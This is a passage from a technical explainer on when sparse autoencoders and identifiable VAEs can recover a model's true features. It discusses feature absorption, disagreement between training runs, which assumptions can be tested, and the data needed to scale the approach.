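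*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a general version of the favourable case. The proof requires that each data point contain at most a fixed number of features, that the features be nearly perpendicular, and that the data be rich enough to show every feature. The result holds even when the number of features is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that such conditions are demanding. It finds that sparse autoencoders can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and never overlap, but when many features are active at once, some shrink or vanish. The analysis also helps explain absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for "animal" might not activate on text about dogs because the "dog" feature already covers it, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network had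 not detected an animal.

Separate training runs may not recover the same features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. A theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree on the features and on when each is active. Both autoencoders must reconstruct the data with little error, and each must use the best-fitting amounts of the features it selects. If two runs disagree substantially, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. Even if they agree, the language model might not use the features they find.

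### Assumptions that real data can test

Each of these guarantees rests partly on facts about factors that nobody observes.

| Source of information | What a developer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Segments or classes | How many there are, and whether the data differ between them | Whether the true factors are independent within each one |
| Pairs of images | How the pairs were collected | Whether each factor sometimes changes without the others |
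| Limits on mixing | Whether the trained decoder respects them | Whether the real process does |
| Sparse features | Reconstruction error and the number of active features | Whether the true features are sparse and nearly perpendicular |

A developer can also fit an iVAE to some segments and test whether its latents are independent in the others. Dependence would show that something is wrong, but independence is weaker evidence, because the rotated first and third latents in the earlier example would also be independent in any segment where both variances stay at 1.

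The theorems for segments and pairs also require each image to determine its factors. Even dSprites violates this requirement, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, and photographs often violate it because one object hides another. Text violates it more severely because words are discrete, although a language model's hidden states are continuous.

The iVAE tests were small. The main simulation had five latents, and the largest had 15 behind 80 observed variables. In the largest, the training objective stopped improving much once the model had about 15 latents, which suggests a way to estimate an unknown number of latents. Under the theorem, a model with as many latents as Steerling-8B has concepts would need more than 33,000 distinct values of u, even if only one parameter of each latent changed. At 1,000 samples per value, as in the simulation, that is over 33 million observations.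 Language models train on far more text, but someone would still have to find an auxiliary variable that changes every latent in a sufficiently different way.
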